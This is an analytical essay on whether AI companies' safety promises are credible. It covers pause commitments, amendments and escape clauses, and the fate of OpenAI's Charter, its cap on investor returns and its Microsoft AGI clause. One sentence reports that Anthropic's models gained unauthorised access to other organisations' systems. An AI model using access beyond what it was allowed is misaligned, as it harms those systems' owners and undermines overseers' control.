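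If a company loses nothing by breaking the promise, both companies sign and the inference fails. Kirmani and Rao similarly wrote that a warranty "cannot serve as a signal" if it comes from a fly-by-night firm, one with no reputation, in a country where customers have no legal recourse. They cited evidence that warranties on durable goods are correlated with reliability, and one experiment suggesting that warranties signal quality only for reputable firms. They also noted that few people would claim on a light bulb's 1,000-hour warranty, because few count the hours. A capability threshold has much the same problem if outsiders cannot measure whether a model has reached it.

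Even with a real penalty, an AI company's promise is in some ways less informative than a good warranty. A manufacturer sells thousands of machines, so breakdowns soon show whether it was right about its failure rate, but an AI company may cross a particular capability threshold only once. In Grossman's model, the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, and both sides can easily tell whether one has occurred. AI companies, however, influence when they reach a threshold and, in most frameworks, judge for themselves whether they have.

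A low estimated probability of having to pause is not always good news. A company that thinks it will never have to pause may have excellent safeguards or may be overconfident, and the promise is equally easy to sign in either case.

Grossman's argument also suggests how to read a vague promise. If a box can hold 100 apples and the seller, who is not allowed to lie, labels it "at least six", a sensible buyer assumes it holds exactly six. If it held seven, the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Likewise, a reader of Google DeepMind's 2024 framework should assume that the company would choose its alternative to a pause whenever that was cheaper.

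This rule can be unfair, though. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but Anthropic quite possibly did not know in 2023 what its ASL-4 safeguards should be. Leaving them undefined was therefore much weaker evidence of bad faith than a seller's silence about the count.

### "I doubt it will happen" or "I would not comply"

An outsider who sees a signature learns, at best, that the benefit exceeded p × min(H, B). This is a product, and very different pairs of numbers give the same result. Consider three companies, each of which gains $0.5 billion by signing:

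- The first puts the trigger at 2%. It would lose $10 billion by pausing and more than that by breaking its word.
- The second puts the trigger at 50%. It would also lose $10 billion by pausing, but expects to get away with $0.4 billion worth of bad press if it doesn't.
- The third puts the trigger at 50% too, and would lose only $0.4 billion by pausing because its safeguards are nearly ready. Breaking its word would cost more.

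All three promisers sign the same text and have the same expected cost of $0.2 billion. The first doubts that the case in which the promise binds will happen, the second would not comply if it did, and the third expects to comply without much trouble. An outsider can't tell them apart by reading the promise more carefully, and needs independent evidence about at least one of the numbers behind the expected cost.

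Public forecasts are the easiest evidence to get. Anthropic's forecasts make it unlikely that the company promised to pause because it doubted the capability would arrive, but it may still have thought it could drop the promise and tolerate the consequences.

How much a company would lose by breaking its promise is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on how other people react. The company has to guess how many of its staff would resign or how angry a government would be, and those people may not know themselves. A company that thinks the trigger very unlikely also has little reason to work out whether it would comply. Nobody prepares for the pause or sets money aside for it, so the promise becomes harder to keep. A company that sincerely doubts the trigger will happen can therefore become unwilling to comply, without anyone having lied at the start.

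### What a cheap promise still discloses

Even if a company could break its promise without penalty, it had to decide what to include. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, singled out catastrophic misuse and self-replication. A reader can compare that list with other companies' lists, or with what independent experts fear, and ask why something is missing.

Cheap talk theory gives some reason to believe this part of the text. A company and the public have similar interests when it comes to whether a model should help someone make a biological weapon, so the company has little to gain by misstating its view. Their interests differ much more over how much money the company should give up to reduce that risk, so its words alone deserve less trust there.

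An outsider can also learn from how detailed each part of a promise is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) found that an OpenAI proposal for regulating the most advanced AI specified some elements, above all preemption (federal rules overriding state laws), far more fully than others. The measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment bodies were much less developed, although everything else depended on them. This difference shows which parts were ready to use, but it does not prove that OpenAI cared more about preemption, since a threshold is harder to define than a legal rule.

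A statement that requires no sacrifice to make can also harm the speaker later. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argued that this is why a government's threats can be informative even when they are easy to make. Threats change how other governments see its intentions, so a government that threatens despite the risk of turning others against it is probably serious. Similarly, a company that publicly describes how its product might contribute to a catastrophe gives lawmakers a reason to regulate it. The description is weaker evidence of sincerity if the company hopes to attract investors with talk of powerful AI, or wants regulation because it would also restrain rivals.

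Some people would object that a public promise always exposes a company to some loss, because it creates a standard by which others can later blame the company. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon used the term "audience costs" for what a leader suffers at home after backing down from a public confrontation, and argued that these costs grow the longer the confrontation lasts. On this view, a promise has no breach cost until the company publishes it. Similarly, Samadi (2026) observed in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that the safety documents of four large developers make a model "publicly answerable" even when the most important evidence stays inside the company.

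Reputation is a good reason not to treat all voluntary commitments as empty talk. Economists have long thought that it can enforce promises where no court does (Klein and Leffler 1981, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*). Spence thought that prominent parties who expect to be in a market repeatedly could build a reputation for reliable signals, unlike the job applicants he studied. The large AI companies are prominent, and they make new safety claims with almost every model.

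But blame has to do enough damage to change what the company does. In the two-firm example, both firms would still break their promise if blame cost them $1 billion. Reputation works best when the people harmed by a breach can punish it, as when a customer who bought a bad washing machine buys another brand next time. When an AI company breaks a promise to pause, its customers get a better model sooner. Most of the risk falls on other people, and the punishment would have to come from employees, investors or governments, some of whom would also lose money from a pause.

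## How should credibility change as the trigger gets closer?

A company may sign a pause commitment when the trigger seems 5% likely and find, two years later, that everyone puts the chance at 30%. The text is the same, but an outsider now has to reconsider the company's expected loss from the promise, how likely the company is to honour it if the trigger occurs, and what the company has revealed by not dropping it. These three things won't necessarily change in the same direction or by the same amount.

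The expected cost of the promise rises in proportion to the probability of reaching the trigger. In the example of two firms that make the same promise, the careful firm would pause at the trigger and lose $2 billion, while the careless firm would break its word and lose $4 billion. For both, the expected cost is six times as high when the probability is 30% as when it is 5%.

The chance that a firm would honour its promise if the trigger occurred may not change, because the probability of the trigger does not affect whether pausing or continuing would then be better for the firm. An outsider who thinks each is equally likely to be the better choice should put the chance of a pause after the trigger at one half, however likely the trigger is.

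This chance changes only if the honouring cost or the breach cost changes, and both probably will. A company close to the trigger usually has a more valuable product to hold back, which raises the honouring cost. If the careful firm's honouring cost grew from $2 billion to $5 billion while its breach cost stayed at $4 billion, it would break its promise too. But the honouring cost could fall if the company came to fear that an accident with its own model would ruin it, and the breach cost could grow as more people paid attention.

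Outsiders learn something from a company leaving its promise in place if the company could have dropped it with less harm to itself than keeping it was likely to cause, but they learn nothing if the company had no way out before the trigger.

### Why a sincere promiser may want to go back

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why a plan that is best when it is made can stop being best later. They called a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given past events and given that later choices will be made the same way. Many good plans fail this test, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

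Patents are one of their examples. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, though, the efficient choice is to refuse the patent and let everyone copy the invention. If governments decided each case this way, people would have much less reason to invent.

A pause commitment resembles the promise of a patent because the promiser gets much of its reward before it has to deliver. Researchers join the company, customers feel reassured and lawmakers turn to other problems. By the time the trigger is close, the company already has most of these benefits but has yet to bear the losses from pausing. This problem can arise without anyone having lied. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker has fixed aims, understands the effects of its actions and considers the whole future, but when it later makes its choice, nothing makes it take account of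 how people's expectations of that choice affected what they did earlier.

In another of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. But people build there anyway because they know the government will then build dams and levees to protect the houses. An AI company's customers could similarly expect no pause and build their businesses around the next model. A pause would then do more harm, and the company would have a better excuse for not pausing.

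A promiser who foresees all this may prefer a weak promise from the start. Governments that fix their exchange rates have the same choice. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the penalty for breaking a commitment as a key reason policymakers hold back from strong ones. An AI company can hold back less visibly by making a strong promise and keeping the right to change it.

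### What if the firms can amend the promise?

Suppose each firm can withdraw its promise before the trigger at an amendment cost A. It will do so if A is less than p × min(H, B), the expected cost of leaving the promise in place.

If amending costs $0.6 billion, the careless firm amends once the probability p passes 15%, because 4p is then more than 0.6. The careful firm amends once p passes 30%, because 2p is then more than 0.6.

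| Amendment cost ($ billion) | Careless firm amends above | Careful firm amends above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | Never |
| 5 | Never | Never |

With a cost of $0.6 billion, an unamended promise is informative only between 15% and 30%. Below 15%, both firms still have one. Between the two figures only the careful firm does, so an outsider who started at even odds should now be certain that the firm is careful. Above 30% both firms have amended, and someone who reads only the current texts can't tell them apart. (Someone who wrote down the dates of the amendments still can.)

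Both promises will be amended before their triggers occur, unless a trigger arrives too suddenly for the firm to react. At 20%, an outsider would know that the firm is careful, but also that it will probably never pause because it will amend its promise first. Trust in the firm can therefore be highest when its promise is worth almost nothing.

If amending the promise costs $3 billion, the careful firm never amends, because it would lose only $2 billion by pausing even if the trigger were certain. The careless firm amends only when the probability of the trigger is above 75%. Outsiders therefore have to wait much longer to learn anything, but if a promise is still in place at 80%, the firm that made it will pause. If amending costs $5 billion, neither firm amends, and outsiders find out which one is careless when it breaks its word.

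A very low amendment cost also leads both firms to sign, however likely the trigger is. Each firm gains $0.5 billion in goodwill by signing, so if it can keep the goodwill and withdraw for $0.2 billion, it comes out at least $0.3 billion ahead.

The example is much simpler than a real case. In it, outsiders know the costs, everyone agrees on the probability, and both firms care only about their own losses. The costs stay fixed as the trigger approaches, and an amendment cancels the whole promise, although a real amendment may keep most of it.

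The example also treats each decision as the firm's last chance to amend. A firm that could safely wait would often do so, since the trigger might recede and make the amendment unnecessary, so amendments would come later than in the table. But amending may become harder near the trigger, when journalists are watching and the motive is obvious, and a firm that expects this has a reason to amend early.

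Firms also amend their promises for honest reasons, such as finding that a test measures the wrong thing. Suppose that, once the trigger is 20% likely, every careless firm amends its promise and 40% of careful firms do so for technical reasons. An outsider who started at even odds should then give an amending firm a 29% chance of being careful (0.4 out of 1.4), which is a real loss of trust but far from proof of bad faith.

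### Why firms might stay in a Windfall Clause

However, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) formally modeled the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. They found that firms in the model rarely wish to withdraw from the pledge, even after they learn how capable their rivals are.

They started from an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that no disaster occurs. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone and winning is worth 1. How much firms dislike losing is represented by a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster.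 If the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a firm with a small lead chooses less safety.

The clause makes the winner donate a share of the prize to good causes. Everyone benefits somewhat from the donations, so losing is less bad and firms cut fewer corners on safety. Bova and colleagues assumed that the clause binds only if every competitor signs, and that firms can't earn windfall profits without risking disaster. They also assumed that the winner pays, though they recognised that such a powerful firm might refuse.

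Suppose the enmity is 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and a dollar donated is worth 70 cents to the firms. Without a clause, the leader's safety and expected payoff are both 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. With a clause requiring the entire prize to be donated, the race becomes completely safe and the leader's payoff rises to 0.7. The leader's best payoff, about 0.8, comes from requiring a donation of about 68%, which is just enough for full safety. The leader would therefore like to weaken the full-donation clause, but would rather keep it than have none. Bova and colleagues concluded that an early pledge is credible because firms would lose by leaving it.

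That conclusion holds only if the race is still dangerous once firms know who is ahead. A leader with an advantage of 0.5 or more would be fully safe without the clause, so staying in would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.7. Bova and colleagues noted that such a leader is worse off, but the case is common. In their standard example of two firms, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader is at least that far ahead 56% of the time.

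Even so, the Windfall Clause model differs from the amendment example in important ways. The two firms in that example had already received their goodwill, so an approaching trigger only made the promise more burdensome. In the model, the main benefit is a safer race, which firms receive only if the race takes place. A higher probability of the trigger raises the cost and the benefit in proportion, so it gives no firm a reason to leave. Leaving also does a firm more harm, because it releases all the others, whereas a company that drops a unilateral promise to pause loses no protection from its rivals.

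The model also compares the clause with having no clause. Firms in the model cannot renegotiate during the race, although the leader's wish for a weaker clause is much the same motive that leads to amendments.

### Escape clauses and other people's expectations

Economists have studied escape clauses mainly by looking at governments that promise to keep their exchange rates fixed. The promise helps hold inflation down, but in a severe recession the country may be better off if the government devalues its currency. If the government faces no penalty for devaluing, it will do so too often.

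Obstfeld (1991) showed in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that a well-chosen penalty could in principle lead a government to devalue only when it should. The penalty has to fall on the policymakers themselves, for example as a loss of political standing, rather than on the country as a whole. METR's escape clause for AI companies imposes such a penalty by requiring an admission to the authorities, but Karnofsky's shorter version does not.

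The right penalty may still fail, because the government's choice depends on what other people expect. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Employers then hire fewer people, and the unemployment gives the government a reason to devalue. In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the same penalty can lead to three outcomes. In the best one, the government has a 13% chance of devaluing in any period. In the other two, the chance is about 83% and 99%, only because people expect devaluation to be more common.

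Obstfeld returned to this idea in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, where he argued that arbitrary shifts in expectations can make a fairly credible promise fragile. He thought older theories, which ignored how governments respond to markets, did little to explain the collapse of Europe's system of linked exchange rates in 1992–93.

Something similar could happen to a pause commitment. If rivals stop believing that a company will pause, they may speed up to stay ahead of it, so it would lose more by pausing. Employees who joined because of the promise may leave early, and then they can't threaten to resign over a breach, so the company would lose less by breaking the promise. It then breaks the promise, as everyone expected. Its credibility could therefore collapse quickly even if the trigger were no closer.

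An escape route can also influence decisions without anyone using it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) considers a government that appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is. The government can still dismiss the banker, at some loss to itself. In an extreme crisis the banker gives way, because the government would otherwise dismiss them. An outsider would see no dismissal and might conclude that the banker was fully independent.

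Several AI companies have a similar arrangement, in which a safety group advises and senior executives decide. If the group expects the executives to overrule it in an emergency, it may soften its advice beforehand. The fact that executives have never overruled the group is therefore weak evidence that it is free to call for a pause.

### Why keeping a promise can lower trust in it

Drazen and Masson (1994), in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, found that keeping a promise when doing so was hard does not always make a promiser more credible. In their model, a government keeps its exchange rate fixed in good times but devalues if unemployment gets too high. By refusing to devalue in a bad year, it shows that it is tough. But if unemployment tends to persist, a tough policy this year can make it harder to hold out next year. Drazen and Masson found support for this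 in the gap between French and German interest rates, which tends to widen when investors fear a devaluation of the franc.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that may have to pause twice. Suppose the company is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic. When its finances are healthy, a committed company keeps its promise to pause 90% of the time and an opportunistic one 10% of the time, so outsiders should put the chance of the first pause at 50%. If the company pauses, they should then put the chance that it is committed at 90%.

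But the company may have used up its cash and lost customers to rivals during the pause. If even a committed company in this weakened state would pause only half the time, and an opportunistic one never would, the chance of a second pause is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. That is lower than before the first pause, although outsiders are now much more confident that the company is committed. If it had fully recovered, the chance would be 82%. An outsider should therefore look at both what a company has given up in the past and what it is still able to give up.

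The strain also depends on how far past the safe level the company has gone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady, slower rate. In the restrained equilibrium they describe, evenly matched firms pause if their models are not too far beyond what safety research can handle, but race if the gap is larger. A pause has to last until safety research catches up. If the models are six months of full-speed progress ahead of safety research, which improves at half that speed, the pause lasts a year. If they are two years ahead, it lasts four years, and the existing models continue to create risk for much of that time.

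A company that is slow to admit that a trigger has occurred may therefore no longer be willing to honour the promise by the time it does. But Fudenberg and Koh also found that racing stops being an equilibrium if the risk of disaster is high enough. As the danger becomes more obvious, fear can give firms a reason to keep the promise, provided that they expect to suffer from the disaster themselves.

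Even a pause that has begun may become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to stop advancing their AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In an example with assumed figures, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. Self-interest can sustain the agreement for almost 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, it could not start.

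### What to look for in real cases

A company close to its trigger can pause or openly break its promise. It can also amend the text, adopt a narrower definition, decline to find that the trigger has occurred, or use an escape clause. If it cares only about its own losses, it will choose whichever option harms it least. An open breach is easy to recognise and rarely looks like the least harmful option, so the quieter alternatives should be more common.

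The two-firm example most directly predicts early amendment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, the share falls to 48%. Zhu did much of the coding with a language model, and no other person coded the texts independently.

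These figures fit the prediction only loosely. Companies might also relax their early drafts because experience showed the drafts were too strict. If companies were amending to escape triggers that had come close, weakenings should probably have become more common over time, but their share fell from 78% in revisions before 2026 to 72% afterwards. Twelve revisions are too few to settle this, and Zhu did not measure how near each company thought its triggers were.

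Companies' announcements of the changes are more suggestive. Their own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A company can weaken a promise more easily if it doesn't draw attention to the change, whatever its motive. Zhu did not infer bad intent, since the people who write these accounts may simply be proud of what they have added. Still, an outsider who relies on the announcements will think the promises are stronger than they are.

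A company can also keep a promise but change what triggers it. Google DeepMind's framework once described a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. As Zhu reported, the next version dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had sharpened its capability levels. Without the number, outsiders have a harder time showing that a model has crossed the threshold.

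Some definitions make the trigger harder to reach over time, even if the company never amends its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* pointed out that Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce certain risks, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. As other companies' models become more capable, fewer of Meta's models will meet that condition, even if they are more dangerous than the ones Meta had in mind when it wrote the promise.

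Reluctance to declare a trigger met is harder to detect, because an outsider has to know what the company's tests found. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. These announcements suggest a willingness to declare, but declaring is easy when the safeguards are ready, as they were when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. A better test is whether a company draws the same conclusion from equally uncertain evidence when it lacks the safeguards and would have to pause for a long time.

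An escape clause deserves most suspicion if a company adds it after the trigger has come close, or if the company loses nothing by using it. The Google DeepMind version that dropped the doubling figure also introduced a provision letting the company consider how much risk its model added compared with competitors' models. This could be sensible, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But it also means that a rival's carelessness can release the company from an obligation.

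A company gives the best evidence that its promise was sincere when it publicly keeps the promise at a loss, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much the company gave up. A company that delays a model for a month and loses $200 million has shown that it will give up that much to keep its word, but not that it would delay a model for a year and lose $10 billion.

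## What happened to OpenAI's promises about AGI?

OpenAI made three promises that depended on AGI or on the profits it might bring. It said it would stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI, limit how much its investors could earn, and keep AGI out of its licence to Microsoft, a major investor. By September 2026 the limit on earnings was gone, and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence almost certainly was too. The promise to stop competing was still on OpenAI's website.

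### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the final stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

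The promise suited a nonprofit that would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe AGI. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed it among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

Honouring the promise would cost OpenAI much more now than in 2018. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates that monitors OpenAI's corporate structure, valued the nonprofit's stake in the business at close to $200 billion. OpenAI has also contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, and would presumably still owe that money if it stopped competing to build AGI.

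### Had the trigger occurred by 2026?

One argument, made in March 2026, was that the trigger in OpenAI's Charter had occurred, so the Charter required OpenAI to stop competing. This had some basis, since Amodei's forecast that January of AI as capable as all humans within two years sounds much like the Charter's suggested trigger. But some of the clause's conditions are harder to satisfy than others.

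Closeness is the easiest condition to meet. If Amodei's forecast was right, Anthropic or another leading company was probably within two years of AGI. But company leaders have tended to expect advances slightly too soon, and if a two-year forecast slips by even a few months, AGI falls outside the Charter's two-year window. The Charter also requires a better-than-even chance that one particular project will succeed, which is harder to reach than a better-than-even chance that any project will.

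The rival must also come close "before we do", which could mean before OpenAI gets close or only before OpenAI finishes building AGI. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, the second reading would require OpenAI to stop and help Anthropic. But if Anthropic had made the same promise, each company would have to stop and help the other, which makes no sense. The first reading avoids this problem, but then the clause wouldn't apply when two companies are level, even though a close race is exactly what OpenAI was worried about.

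OpenAI's optimism about its progress makes the condition harder to meet under the first reading. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Critics can cite this as evidence that AGI is close, but it also lets OpenAI argue that nobody else is ahead.

The Charter contains no test for whether a project is "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", so OpenAI could decide either way about Anthropic without contradicting the Charter. Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military use, which might count in its favour. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which might count against it, though Not For Private Gain considered a similar incident at OpenAI arguably more serious.

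The Charter also doesn't specify who decides whether the promise applies. In practice OpenAI decides, and it would lose a great deal by deciding that the promise does apply. Because the Charter refers to case-by-case agreements, the rival would also have to accept OpenAI's help and negotiate its terms, although OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's permission. So the March argument was plausible about how close AGI was, but it could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

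### New principles beside the old Charter

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Altman (2026). The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to stop competing. In a Euronews article, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared them with the Charter and correctly found "no mention of stepping aside to help a greater cause". But a subheading in the article said that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", which doesn't follow, because OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter.

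The passage in the new principles closest to the Charter clause is under resilience. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in one way, since it could apply even if no rival were ahead. But Altman described an expectation, with no stated trigger, and collaborating with a rival is a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete with it.

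Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the Charter or explain how the new principles related to it.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause intact. Not For Private Gain found it there again in September, but added that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regarded the obligation. Other statements suggest that the company now thinks in different terms. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that, from a commercial perspective, "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. In 2018, OpenAI had described competition mainly as a threat to safety and offered its own withdrawal as a remedy.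 The November post also proposed shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence, so OpenAI was still worried about danger.

### Who could enforce the clause?

The clause might well have lapsed in 2025 if two state officials had not intervened. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and ending the nonprofit's control of it. The plan did not mention the Charter. When a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, the company replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had misunderstood its "ongoing commitment to its founding principles".

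The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan. They negotiated for about a year and included the Charter in their conditions for not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that the new company will use the Charter's principles "to execute the mission". The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter and lets the nonprofit keep the power to appoint the company's directors.

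This gives California a real but narrow power of enforcement. If OpenAI took the Charter down, the state could go to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. But while the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice of certain changes, such as a change to the company's mission or a move out of California, edits to the Charter are not among them. The agreement identifies the Charter by its web address and doesn't make clear whether OpenAI could change the text at that address.

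Making OpenAI stop competing would be much harder. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain welcomed the return of the Charter but pointed out that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. The clause is not in the certificate, and a rival that wanted OpenAI's help has no contract to sue on.

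An attorney general could try to enforce the clause indirectly. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide "safety and security issues". The clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety", so the attorney general could argue that this rule covers it and that the directors may not refuse to stop merely because stopping would be expensive. The state would then have to persuade a court that a particular rival was close to AGI and shared OpenAI's values, using a text that leaves nearly all the details for later.

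### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 because it needed more money than donors would give. It capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. The Windfall Clause has a similar aim, but its limits are based on a company's profits as a share of the world economy rather than on each investor's returns.

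In 2023, OpenAI said it had capped returns for safety as well as to share the benefits. The cap would give it less incentive "to attempt to capture value without bound" and to deploy something catastrophically dangerous along the way.

The 2025 restructuring removed the cap. In exchange, the nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit's earlier stake had reportedly been about 2%, plus everything above the cap.

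Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends mostly on how likely enormous profits are. Suppose, to simplify, that the old rules would have given the nonprofit 2% of the first $1 trillion paid out to owners and everything above that. The new rules give it 26% of the total, leaving the warrant aside.

| Total paid out to owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
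|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If these were the only two outcomes, the new arrangement would be worth more to the nonprofit on average only if the larger outcome were less than about 2% likely. The warrant improves the new arrangement, but it would have to raise the nonprofit's share from 26% to about 90% to match the old arrangement in the larger outcome. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the final caps, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

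The exchange also changed the nonprofit's incentives. The cap had been meant, roughly, to keep the profit motive from favouring speed over caution. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant, which pays only if the company grows fast enough, would make the nonprofit favour speed even when caution might be better for the public.

In May 2025 Altman said that a capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Competition should indeed make gigantic profits less likely for any one company, but if so, investors would have lost little by keeping the cap.

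Investors were not willing to leave the cap on their returns in place. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured to let investors hold shares without caps. Perhaps they disliked a complicated structure that was hard to value and sell. They may also have thought there was a fair chance that the cap would limit their returns. Microsoft's investment of $13.8 billion was worth about $135 billion after the restructuring, nearly ten times as much.

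The cap would take effect only after extraordinary profits, but it became a burden to OpenAI much earlier, when the company needed money from people who hoped for those profits. The expected cost of keeping a promise normally matters only to the promiser's own planning, but here new investors could in effect make OpenAI bear that cost in advance.

### Microsoft's rights and the meaning of AGI

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal would not cover AGI, which in theory left the nonprofit free to decide that AGI should not be a commercial product.

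A contract that ends at AGI needs a way to tell when AGI has arrived, and the companies kept changing theirs. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the public wording:

| Date | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | What AGI would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No public test beyond the Charter's definition | Its licence would not cover AGI |
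| 2023 | Systems able to earn the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Its licence would not cover AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | It would lose some exclusive rights, its share of revenue and access to research methods, but keep access to models |
| April 2026 | No test in the announced terms | Apparently nothing |

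The 2023 definition, which The Information reported in December 2024, has little to do with intelligence. A system could outperform people at most work and still earn modest profits because rivals sold something similar, and a system could earn $100 billion without being AGI in the Charter's sense. The definition makes more sense as protection for Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay the earliest investors everything they were due.

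The biggest change came in October 2025, on the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI. AGI would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would expire in 2030 in any case. Most of the original promise was therefore already gone, since OpenAI would no longer withhold AGI from Microsoft.

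In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for identifying it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as did The Verge. They are probably right, although the companies did not say so directly, and the announcement did not cover what had happened to the earlier term on research methods.

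### Why Microsoft got a negotiation

OpenAI would lose by declaring that the Charter's trigger had occurred, so an outsider should worry that it would declare too late or never. Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI because that would free it from obligations to Microsoft, so Microsoft had to worry that OpenAI would declare too early. Microsoft had the money, lawyers and contractual rights to guard against that, and the $100 billion test and the panel of experts both made an early declaration harder.

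Since neither company could rewrite the contract alone, each had to offer the other something. In October 2025 Microsoft obtained rights to models built after AGI and the $250 billion order for computing services. In return, it supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and a declaration of AGI could no longer affect OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025.

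Both sides had a legitimate reason to prefer a fixed date. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $4 billion a year, and there is an even chance that AGI ends the payments after one year or that they last six years. Microsoft would receive either $4 billion or $24 billion, an average of $14 billion. If the companies agree on a fixed $14 billion, neither loses on average, both can plan, and they avoid an expensive dispute over whether a model counts as AGI. Such a dispute becomes more likely as models improve.

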